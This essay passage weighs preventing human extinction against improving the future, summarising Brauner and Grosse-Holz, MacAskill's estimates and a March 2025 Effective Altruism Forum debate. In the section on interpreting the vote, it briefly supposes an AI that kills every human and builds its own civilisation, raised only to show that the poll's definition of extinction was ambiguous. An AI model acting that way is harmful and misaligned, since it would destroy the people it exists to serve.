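Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that unintended side effects on powerless creatures will average out at zero. Factory farming is the obvious objection, because people created it without wanting animals to suffer. In the forum discussion of their essay, a reader called Michael replied that indifference usually makes things worse. Farmers have bred chickens to be productive, which has left the birds in chronic pain. People might use digital minds as tools in the same way, especially if they wrongly believed that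 the minds felt nothing. The reply conceded that this part of the essay was speculative and put more weight on its later arguments.

One of those later arguments is that the universe may not stay empty without us. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. He also gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, our extinction would leave this region empty only a quarter of the time, and preventing it would be worth about 75% less, provided the newcomers were as good as we are. If Carter is right that evolving intelligence takes several very improbable steps, these estimates are much too high. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the newcomers might be worse than us, which would be a reason to prevent our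 extinction even if our record were mixed.

They also point out that efforts to prevent extinction often promote peace and cooperation between countries, which should improve the future too. They give less weight to the idea that our descendants could decide later whether the future was worth continuing, because most of the bad futures they imagine have cruel or indifferent rulers, who wouldn't use that choice well. They conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their results, and roughly neutral on some others.

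How much weight someone gives to suffering can matter more than all of this. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of one worth −100. The expected value is 60, but if each unit of suffering counts five times as much as a unit of happiness, it falls to 80 − 100 = −20. The case for improving the future depends less on this disagreement, because the gain, S·ΔF, is positive whether F is positive or negative.

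### The forum's debate

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, debated this choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked them whether they agreed that one more person or dollar would do more good by making our extinction less likely than by improving the futures in which we survive. Users voted on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and many gave their reasons.

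Several people who favoured preventing extinction did so because they couldn't see how to improve the future reliably. A user called Buck thought that making good futures better was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett agreed that it was difficult. He added that people a century ago would have approved of futures that now seem bad to him, so he was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure it exists. Another user replied that if our moral views are so unreliable, the future may be bad, which would be a reason not to protect it.

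Derek Shiller, who had argued for replacing humanity with better-off successors, pointed out that everyone has reason to worry about extinction, while few people think about how to reach a worthwhile future. John Salter expected the far future to be bad on average, so he thought reducing the risk of extinction would only multiply the harm. When asked why he didn't work to increase the risk, he said that would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. David Mathers wrote that he had no idea.

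The vote is hard to interpret. A footnote defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that came from Earth. MacAskill warned in a post collected in EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* that if an AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, this would count as survival. Someone whose main aim was to stop AI from killing everyone might therefore have to vote for improving the future. At least one user said he had ignored the footnote and voted using the ordinary meaning of extinction. The organisers' closing post, *Best of: Existential Choices Week*, showed the final vote as a picture and named no winner. In *DIY debate week*, a forum staff member explained that they had added comments to these polls more to encourage people to take a position than to measure opinion.

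Some users rejected choosing between the two aims. jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, wrote that few projects predictably serve one and not the other, and that publicly trading off extinction prevention against other goals would put off potential allies. Owen Cotton-Barratt also thought much of the work people do affects both. A treaty that prevented a nuclear war, for instance, would make us more likely to have descendants and would probably leave them a more peaceful world.
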